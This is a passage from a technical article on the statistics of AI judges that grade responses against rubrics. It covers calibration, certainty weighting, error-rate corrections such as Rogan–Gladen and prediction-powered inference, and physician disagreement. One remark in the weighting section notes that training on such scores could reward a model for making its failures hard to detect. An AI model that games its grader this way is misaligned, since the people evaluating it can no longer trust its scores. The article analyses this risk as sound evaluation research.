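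RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions with two answers each, one from the original dataset and one from a small Qwen3 model. Each rubric has 6 to 11 criteria, and the team reworded negative criteria so that an answer meets them by avoiding the fault. GPT-4o supplied these labels too.

The study therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o. To check GPT-4o, a member of the research team labelled 600 PointRubric decisions without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The two agreed on 90.9% of the decisions, weighted by importance, and disagreed mostly about qualities such as completeness and clarity. This is reassuring, but PointRubric is a fairly easy test because GPT-4o wrote most of the deliberately good and bad responses, and the team kept only questions for which GPT-4o gave one response full marks and another at most 3 out of 10.

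On the science questions, the team used macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's "met" labels that are right with the share of met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for "unmet", and 1 is perfect. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the choice of method made an enormous difference:

| Method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
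|---|---|---|
| Generated verdict | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Token probability | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The small model was far too lenient when it generated verdicts. It wrongly credited 33.7% of all criteria and wrongly refused 4.2%, compared with 6.7% and 9.0% for the classifier. For example, one criterion required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass. The answer named fusion without explaining this, but the model's generated verdict marked the criterion as met.

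The classifier has an advantage partly because it learned from GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 other questions, while the model behind the other two methods had no such training. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model itself on GPT-4o's labels, its generated verdicts reached only 0.708 on the science questions. The classifier's clear lead on the science rubrics did not extend to PointRubric, where the same kind of training brought generated verdicts to 90.2% weighted accuracy, above the classifier's 87.5%.

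For the second view, it matters more whether the classifier's output is a probability. The study calls it one but does not report a calibration error. Training also weighted met and unmet criteria differently, which tends to move a classifier's outputs away from the true frequencies.

The team then used the soft scores as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions, and GPT-4o graded its answers to 100 reserved questions. The score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier as the judge. With verdicts generated by the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, so the classifier's speed advantage is better established than its quality advantage. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the classifier-trained model's answer in 72 of 100 cases and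 the untrained model's in 6.

Larger classifiers agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but were worse for training. Training with the 4-billion-parameter classifier led to a score of 0.588, compared with 0.506 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The team examined 32 responses from each of several runs and found that the largest classifier gave almost every response a reward near 1. This likely explains the lower score, because the model had hardly any differences in reward to learn from.

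These rewards are also evidence about calibration. If the soft scores were the probabilities of GPT-4o's verdicts, the average reward should roughly match GPT-4o's average score. The average reward was 0.911 for the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier, compared with a GPT-4o score of 0.643, and 1.000 for the 8-billion-parameter classifier, compared with 0.506. The rewards and the final scores come from different questions, and the sample of rewards is small, but differences this large suggest that the soft scores had stopped working as probabilities by that stage. Training changes the responses that the judge sees, so yes-or-no rewards carry the same danger, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

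### Overconfident judges

Tests of judges from 2024 and 2025 found that the judges' confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Tian and colleagues gave up to 14 models 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one, and measured the models' confidence in three ways. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for three of the judges.

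| Judge | Accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error with ten samples | Error of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 12 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4o was right about half the time, yet its ten answers to a question usually agreed, which is direct evidence that consistency is not the same as the chance of being right. GPT-4.1 is HealthBench's original judge, but choosing between two difficult answers is a different task from checking one criterion. Tian and colleagues also had one model read all the other models' decisions and explanations before making its own decision. When Qwen3-235B did this, its accuracy reached 86% and the error in its stated confidence fell from about 12 points to 6, but GPT-4o did not improve when given the same material.

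These models are old enough that their exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Which kind of soft score to trust is a more lasting question, and the evidence is mixed. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. The average gap between the probability and the observed frequency was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability that one response was better averaged 0.98, that response was better only 61% of the time, compared with 76% when the stated probability averaged 0.88.

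Landesberg's explanation is that token probabilities reflect confidence after the model has chosen an answer, while asking for a probability makes it take the uncertainty into account. But in Tian and colleagues' test, token probabilities had the smaller error for DeepSeek-R1. No method is best for every model, so developers have to test the options on their own judge.

A badly calibrated number can still be useful for deciding which cases people should check. Landesberg also asked a judge for a 95% interval around each of its quality scores, and the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time. Even so, the expected improvement from a reference label was 3.6 times as large for the fifth of prompts with the widest intervals as for the fifth with the narrowest.

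### Carrying a correction to another domain

If criteria that a judge scores at 0.9 are met only about 75% of the time, the score can be corrected to 0.75. Temperature scaling does this with a single number T, by raising the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling also adjusts the odds but uses two adjustable numbers, so it can move all the scores up or down as well as stretch or compress them. Fitting either method requires some cases where we already know whether the criterion was met.

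Both methods normally preserve the order of individual soft scores, but they can change the order of responses, because a rubric adds several scores together. Suppose one response has soft scores of 0.9 and 0.5 on two equally weighted criteria, and another has 0.71 on both. The second is ahead by 1.42 to 1.40. After temperature scaling with T = 2, the first is ahead by 1.25 to 1.22. A wrong correction can therefore change which response wins.

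Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. The judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. The main experiment used eight open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and every ordered pair of domains, for a total of 448 transfers. Without correction, the average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5.

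| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted in another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling fitted in another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled cases from the right domain helped more than a correction fitted on another domain. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because it also learns how often answers were right in the original domain. In about a fifth of the fits, the judge's scores had almost no effect, and every answer got a probability close to that domain's average. Even the best correction left an average Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than always answering 0.5, so adjusting the scores could not make up for judges that could barely tell right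 answers from wrong ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study and now more than a year old, started with a better Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other domains worsened that score by 0.052, while fitting the scaling on 16 cases from the new domain improved it by the same amount. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that a correction fitted on other domains can do more harm when the original probabilities are already fairly good.

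Some labels from the new domain are necessary unless one makes assumptions about it. For example, a judge could see identical cases and give identical scores in two domains, even though 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same estimate of the share of right answers in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

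The study has only 40 questions per domain and measures the correctness of whole answers, so its percentages may not carry over to rubric criteria. The small-judge classifier provides some evidence about criteria: it was trained on science rubrics and reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a classifier trained on medicine. Its ability to tell met from unmet criteria transferred fairly well, but this does not establish that its probabilities were as reliable in the new domain.

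### Weighting criteria by certainty

Instead of giving partial credit for an uncertain criterion, Pan and colleagues make it count for less. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), has four steps:

1. The judge checks each criterion under six differently worded prompts. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and a tie counts as met.
2. The same procedure runs on about 2,000 criteria with known labels. For each one, the software records the distance between the share of "met" answers and the correct label. The distance is 0 if all six answers were right and 1 if all six were wrong.
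3. For a new criterion, the software measures the distance between the share of "met" answers and the verdict itself, since the correct label is unknown. With N labelled cases, the raw weight is (1 + the number of labelled cases with at least that distance) ÷ (N + 1).
4. The software divides the raw weights by their sum, so that each response's weights add up to 1. The score is the total weight of the criteria with a "met" verdict.

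The raw weight is a conformal p-value, which ranks a new case against known ones without assuming any particular distribution. It is not a probability of being right, as an invented set of 2,000 labelled cases can illustrate:

| Split of the six answers | Labelled cases with at least this distance | Raw weight | Share of such verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 91% |
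| 5 to 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 to 2 | 300 | 0.15 | 67% |
| 3 to 3 | 240 | 0.12 | 50% |

A 5-to-1 verdict is right almost as often as a unanimous one here, but it gets only a fifth of the weight. A unanimous verdict always has a distance of 0, and therefore a raw weight of 1, no matter how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

Pan and colleagues prove that for every α between 0 and 1, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a raw weight of α or less is at most α. Correct verdicts will therefore rarely receive very low weights. The proof assumes that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same source. Training can break this assumption by changing the responses. Pan and colleagues note that the result does not ensure low weights for wrong verdicts, and the bound would hold even if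 every criterion had a raw weight of 1.

The case for URW therefore rests on its results, which are good. It beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of three recent judges and five sets of response pairs with known preferences. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench and from 62.5% to 75.9% on a set about following precise instructions. Taking the majority of the six answers without changing the weights raised accuracy much less, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

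The improvement was larger when URW was used in training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with URW won 76.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, versus 61.9% when trained with equal weights. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 65.7%, versus 55.1% with equal weights.

In at least one comparison, the quality of the rubric mattered far more than the weighting. With Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge, replacing RubricBench's human-written rubrics with machine-written ones reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 53.8%, and URW recovered only 1.3 points. The labels in these tests are preferences between whole responses, so the results show that the weighted scores agree better with people's choices, but not that the verdicts with low weights were wrong more often.

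Weighting by certainty also changes how much each criterion counts. Suppose a rubric has two equally important criteria, one about format and one about stating a safe dose. A response clearly has the right format, and the judge marks the dose as missing in four of six answers. With the raw weights in the table, URW gives a score of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.15) = 0.87. If the dose were plainly missing, the score would be 0.5. The response gains 0.37 because the judge was unsure about its failure, so training on such scores could reward a model for making its failures hard to detect. If there were really a one in three chance that the dose is stated, the expected score would be (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 0.67.

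URW replaces equal weights with its own, but multiplying an expert's points by URW's weights would cause a similar problem. A 10-point safety criterion with a raw weight of 0.15 would count for less than a 2-point formatting criterion with a raw weight of 1. Pan and colleagues observe that format is usually easy to judge and that tone, helpfulness and content quality are harder. Weighting by certainty therefore shifts a rubric's emphasis towards the criteria that are easiest to check, which may not be the ones its writers thought most important.

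## Third view: the verdict is a measurement whose errors can be corrected

The third view treats an AI judge like a medical screening test, which can be wrong about individual patients and still show how common a disease is, as long as doctors know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Researchers estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample, then use a formula to remove the expected effect of those errors from the average score.

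Correcting a score requires a separate rate for each kind of error, not just the judge's overall accuracy. In LifeSearch's expert-labelled sample, 15.75% of verdicts were wrong. At that error rate across all of LifeSearch, and ignoring the weights, the best agent's score of 63.4% would correspond to a true score of about 48% if every error credited an unmet criterion, and about 79% if every error rejected a met one.

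### From error rates to a corrected pass rate

Sensitivity, written q₁, is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met. Specificity, written q₀, is the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge marks as unmet. Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of all criteria that are in fact met. The judge rightly credits a share q₁ of the met criteria and wrongly credits a share 1 − q₀ of the unmet ones, so its expected pass rate is

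r = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7, and responses meet 500 of 1,000 criteria. The judge credits 450 of the 500 met criteria and 150 of the 500 unmet ones, so it reports a pass rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. Solving the equation for θ reverses this:

θ = (r + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, θ = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

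If 750 of 1,000 criteria are truly met, this judge wrongly fails 75 of them and wrongly passes 75 of the other 250, so the errors cancel out and the raw pass rate is correct. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. When the same judge scores two systems, subtracting one pass rate from the other removes the constant 1 − q₀, but a true gap of 10 points still shrinks to 6.

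Judges are often too lenient. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that judges marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of the items in one set as met, compared with 47.1% in the human labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of human and AI peer reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. The formula lowers an observed match rate of 5% to about 2%, because false matches make up much of such a low rate. It hardly changes a rate of 20%, because the judge's false matches and missed matches almost cancel out at that rate. In the study, the correction likewise mattered most for pairs that included a human reviewer, which matched 5% to 8% of the time, and it moved the rate for pairs of AI reviewers by less than one percentage point.

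### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Let n be the number of criteria that only the judge graded, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of met and unmet criteria in the human-labelled sample. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

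A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and such intervals should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly for small samples. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term in the brackets, so once n is large, the number of human labels determines the interval's width.

The interval widens as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1, because the judge's pass rate then hardly depends on the true rate. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.6, the pass rate rises only from 40% to 60% as the true rate goes from 0 to 100%, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. At q₀ + q₁ = 1, the judge passes met and unmet criteria equally often, so no correction is possible.

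For the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, suppose people label 100 met and 100 unmet criteria and the judge grades a very large number of criteria. The corrected rate of 50% then has an interval from about 41% to 59%. Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points when this judge passes 30% of cases, although the variance formula suggests closer to 400. That pass rate is unusually favourable because the judge would pass 30% of cases even if none were truly met, so the true rate is near zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. When the judge passes 60% of cases, an interval that narrow requires about 640 labels.

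In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 judged cases, the corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost always missed it, except at a few true rates. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so a model with an estimated win rate of 50% might have a true rate of about 40% or 60%.

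The same labels can estimate the true rate without a judge. At a true rate of 50%, 200 randomly chosen human labels give an interval of ±0.07, narrower than the ±0.09 of the corrected rate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 0.85, the corrected rate never has a narrower interval than the labels alone, whatever the true rate. At 0.9, the corrected rate has the narrower interval for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to improve on the labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

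Uncertainty about the judge's error rates also makes it harder to show that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, allowing for sampling error in the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge correctly identifies 90% of failures and 90% of non-failures, people label 100 cases and the judge grades 10,000. By the paper's formula, the model passes at the 5% significance level only if its corrected failure rate is below about 19%. If the error rates were known exactly, 24% would be low enough. The paper calls this loss from estimating the error rates the oracle gap.

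### Correcting a weighted score

A rubric score is more complicated than a pass rate because criteria carry different points, some of them negative. Extending the formula to weighted rubrics only requires applying it to each criterion, but this derivation is new and does not come from Lee and colleagues' paper.

Write J for q₀ + q₁ − 1, and suppose every criterion has the same sensitivity and specificity. The expected verdict on a criterion is J × S + (1 − q₀), which equals q₁ if the criterion is met and 1 − q₀ if it is not. Multiplying by the points, adding up the criteria and dividing by the positive points gives

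expected score = J × true score + (1 − q₀) × (sum of all points ÷ sum of the positive points)

In the antibiotics example, all the points add up to 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6, and the positive points add up to 10. The true score is 0.8. With the same error rates as before, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66. Applying the correction gives (0.66 − 0.18) ÷ 0.6 = 0.8, the true score.

The correction recovers the true score only on average. If the judge graded this response perfectly, the reported score would be 0.8 and the "corrected" score would be 1.03, above the maximum. With the one mistake in the original example, the reported score was 0.4, and the correction would lower it to 0.37. So the formula is useful for an average over many responses, with the ratio of all points to positive points averaged in the same way. The formula no longer holds if each response's score has a floor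 of zero, and neither does the expected score under the second view.

The error rates must also describe the same unit as the observed rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out in an audit of AI agents that handle transactions. Error rates for single criteria can't correct the share of responses that pass a whole rubric. In one batch from the audit, the judge flagged no problems, which left nothing to correct. That judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that the batch was clean.

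### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how much the judge overstates the score in a labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's overall result:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all cases − average of (V − S) in the labelled sample

If the judge passes 60% of all criteria, and its pass rate on the labelled sample is 10 points above the human pass rate, the estimate is 50%. The method also works with whole rubric scores in place of V and S, which accounts for points, negative criteria and floors, but people must then check every criterion for each response in the sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to a similar problem in search, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole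 query.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other cases − judge's pass rate in the labelled sample)

At λ = 0 the formula does not use the judge's scores, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best λ is smaller for a worse judge, so a useless judge does little harm.

Statistical theory sets a lower limit on the variance of any well-behaved estimator for data of this kind, and the efficient influence function (EIF) shows how to reach it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the EIF estimator for judges. With yes-or-no verdicts, the estimator uses the labelled sample to find how often a criterion is truly met after each verdict. In the example with 1,000 criteria, 450 of the 600 "yes" verdicts are right and 50 of the 400 "no"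 verdicts are wrong. A "yes" therefore counts as 0.75 and a "no" as 0.125, and the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. In effect, the method replaces each verdict with a calibrated soft score, so here the second and third views lead to the same calculation.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI++ with the best λ has the same variance as the EIF estimator. Ordinary PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas give the following 95% intervals for the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, assuming a true rate of 50%, 200 random labels and a very large number of verdicts.

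| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.089 |
| PPI | ±0.060 |
| PPI++ or EIF | ±0.055 |

With PPI++, the judge makes 200 labels worth about 320. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the general formula. If people label m of N cases and the correlation between verdicts and labels is ρ, each label is worth

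1 ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example reaches 0.375, so even a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 are barely worth the trouble.

Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and the labelled cases have to be a random sample. If people label mainly the cases that look suspicious, the correction reflects the judge's errors on those cases rather than on all cases. Skipping the correction is riskier. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores often found differences that did not exist, even when the judge agreed closely with people. Tests corrected with PPI kept the false positive rate near the intended level.

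Real judges can be much worse than the one in the table. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models using human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J between 0.14 and 0.46. They used only 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the EIF estimator were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. By the usual formula for a proportion, the labels alone would give a width of about 0.25, so judges this weak added little or nothing.

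### Reusing labels for new cases

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled sample comes from a different population than the one being scored. Suppose people label responses from an old model that meets 25% of its criteria, and a developer wants to score a new model that meets 50%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The judge passes 45% of the old model's criteria, which is 20 points too many, and 60% of the new model's, which is 10 points too many.

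PPI subtracts the 20 points and estimates 40% for the new model. The EIF estimator uses the share of criteria that the old model truly met after each verdict, and estimates 32%. Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates 50%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where only the true rate differed between the two populations.

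An evaluator might therefore want to label only one model's responses and reuse the judge's error rates for every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The table gives the estimated biology accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
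|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared labelled sample | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a labelled sample per model | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, a labelled sample per model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts ranked Qwen higher. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Its 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Separate samples removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated the gap at about three times its true size.

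Sharing labels within PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that removing the bias requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. In the example with the old and new models, the estimate then becomes 0.25 + (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is right only because J is the same for both models.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the models' J values, with its confidence interval. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but sharing them can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003. With the shared correction, Gemma still appeared to be behind by 0.089 under one judge and 0.057 under the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

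### Error rates that vary between criteria

The main objection to the third view is that a judge has no single sensitivity and specificity. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers so that the correct label for every criterion was known in advance. Each question had its own checklist of ten elements, and many answers contained a similar but different statement in place of a missing element. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present, but only 0.1% of the present ones as absent.

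The judge's error rate varied a lot between checklist lines, which those averages don't show. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. The judge graded about 14 answers on each line, so it was wrong roughly a third of the time on those five and less than 4% of the time on the others.

Estimating error rates for each criterion would solve this, but it is impractical when each criterion is written for a single prompt. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. Ten met and ten unmet examples of each would require about 970,000 human labels, and the estimates would still be rough.

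Variation in error rates doesn't always invalidate the correction. If the labels are a random sample of one model's criteria, the average error rates reflect that model's mix of easy and hard criteria, and the formula for its pass rate remains valid. The correction is less reliable for weighted scores. Suppose that in the antibiotics example the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the negative criterion and 0.7 on the others. The expected score is then 0.76, and correcting it with a specificity of 0.7 for every criterion gives 0.97. The true score is 0.8, so the raw score was closer. Estimating error rates separately for positive and negative criteria, with each label weighted by its points, avoids this mistake.

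A judge's error rates may also change as the model it grades improves. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often credited responses that met only part of a criterion. A weak model may leave out a required warning, while a stronger one gives a vague version, which is harder for a judge to reject. The judge's specificity would then fall even with the same judge and rubric, and correcting the strong model's score with labels from the weak model's responses would make it too high. Mistakes in the human labels add to the problem, because the estimated error rates then describe the judge's agreement with the labellers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes.

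### Working with few labels

One solution is to pool similar criteria, such as all those about doses or all those about tone. Each group gets its own error rates and its own correction, and the overall score combines the corrected groups. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses. The method assumes that the labelled cases in each group are typical of the rest of the group, and it needs many labels. If 200 labels are split among ten groups, each group has perhaps ten labelled cases of unmet criteria. If the true specificity is 0.7, an estimate from ten cases has a standard deviation of 0.14.

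With so few labels, chance alone can produce implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore allow only error rates within a 75% interval based on the labelled sample. Within those limits, they choose the true rate and error rates that together make the labels and verdicts most probable. If the judge wrongly credited 3 of 10 unmet criteria, for example, the estimated rate of false credits must be between about 18% and 49%. More labels narrow the interval.

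This method accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. On data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group increased the reduction to as much as 30%, mainly when labels were scarce. These gains are useful, but a 30% lower squared error is only about a 16% lower typical error. The method works well if the true error rates are inside or close to the bounds. The proofs by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues cover fixed error rates chosen in advance, not intervals calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

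A judge can also decline to answer when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a labelled sample to set a threshold for how much uncertainty to accept. For each possible threshold, they count the judge's errors among the labelled cases that fall within it and calculate a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. If the judge made 10 errors in 200 accepted cases, the observed rate would be 5% but the upper limit would be about 8%, so the threshold would meet a maximum error rate of 10% but not 5%. When the judge is too unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still too unsure.

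The team tested the method on short factual answers. The table shows the share of cases the judge still decided when Qwen3-8B was both the judge and the model under test.

| Set of questions | Maximum error rate 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% |

Average error rates stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But a small judge could meet a strict limit only by leaving nearly all cases to people. The formal guarantee assumes that the labelled and new cases are independent draws from the same source and that the thresholds are fixed in advance. The main method searches many pairs of thresholds, which weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also provide a stricter version that accounts for the search. The limit applies to accepted verdicts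 as a whole, so the judge could still be wrong much more often on one type of criterion.

Abstention also leaves gaps in a rubric score. People have to grade the criteria the judge skips, because averaging only the accepted verdicts would give too much weight to criteria that are easy to judge. If the judge decides 80% of the criteria with an error rate of at most 5%, and people grade the other 20% correctly, at most 4% of all verdicts are wrong, so the pass rate is off by at most 4 percentage points. A weighted score could be off by more if the errors fall on the most heavily weighted criteria.

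## Fourth view: some criteria have no single true answer

When researchers use human labels to correct a judge's errors, they assume that each label records whether the criterion is met. On the fourth view, some criteria have no single true answer to record. Suppose the response in the antibiotics example had ended with "get checked if you still feel unwell next week". One physician counts this as advising the user to see a doctor if a fever persists, since a lasting fever would make anyone feel unwell. Another does not, because the response never mentions fever. Both know the medicine and have read the response carefully. A label of 1 or 0 would hide that either answer is reasonable, and a judge that disagreed with the label would not be mistaken.

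*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a task may have no single correct answer. A task can be ambiguous because context is missing, as when a criterion asks for a safe dose but nobody has given the patient's age. It can also be vague because a concept is poorly defined, as with "shows empathy". Combining several requirements in one criterion can add further vagueness.

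People sometimes disagree about whether a response meets a criterion because one of them has misread the response, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the criterion has no true answer. The case for this view depends on how much disagreement remains once such mistakes are excluded.

### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements that come with HealthBench, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one response in one conversation, checked against one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases.

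Borgohain and Mariathas then modelled each label as the sum of an overall average, a criterion effect, a physician effect and a remainder. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, since responses meet some criteria far more often than others. The physician explained 2.4%, so differences in general strictness hardly mattered. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Neither the criterion nor the physician explained the remaining 81.8% of the variance.

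The 81.8% remainder includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the case. If one response clearly recommends emergency care and another clearly doesn't, that difference adds to the remainder even when two physicians agree about both responses.

The study's figures allow a rough split of the remainder. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.181. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up about 61% of the total variance, or 58% after subtracting differences in how strict physicians are overall. The rest of the remainder, about 23% of the total variance, comes from differences between responses that physicians agree about.

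Even the 58% mixes different sources of disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so when two physicians disagreed, they may have consistently read the criterion differently, or one of them might have given a different verdict the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no data to test this.

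Another obstacle is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. If, on every case, 87% of physicians would give the same answer, two chosen at random would disagree about 22.5% of the time. They would disagree just as often if physicians split evenly on 45% of cases and agreed completely on the rest. The first pattern could easily come from occasional mistakes about a criterion that has a true answer, while the second would be much better evidence for the fourth view. With two graders per case, the overall rate of disagreement doesn't show which pattern produced it.

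### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare rates of disagreement in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
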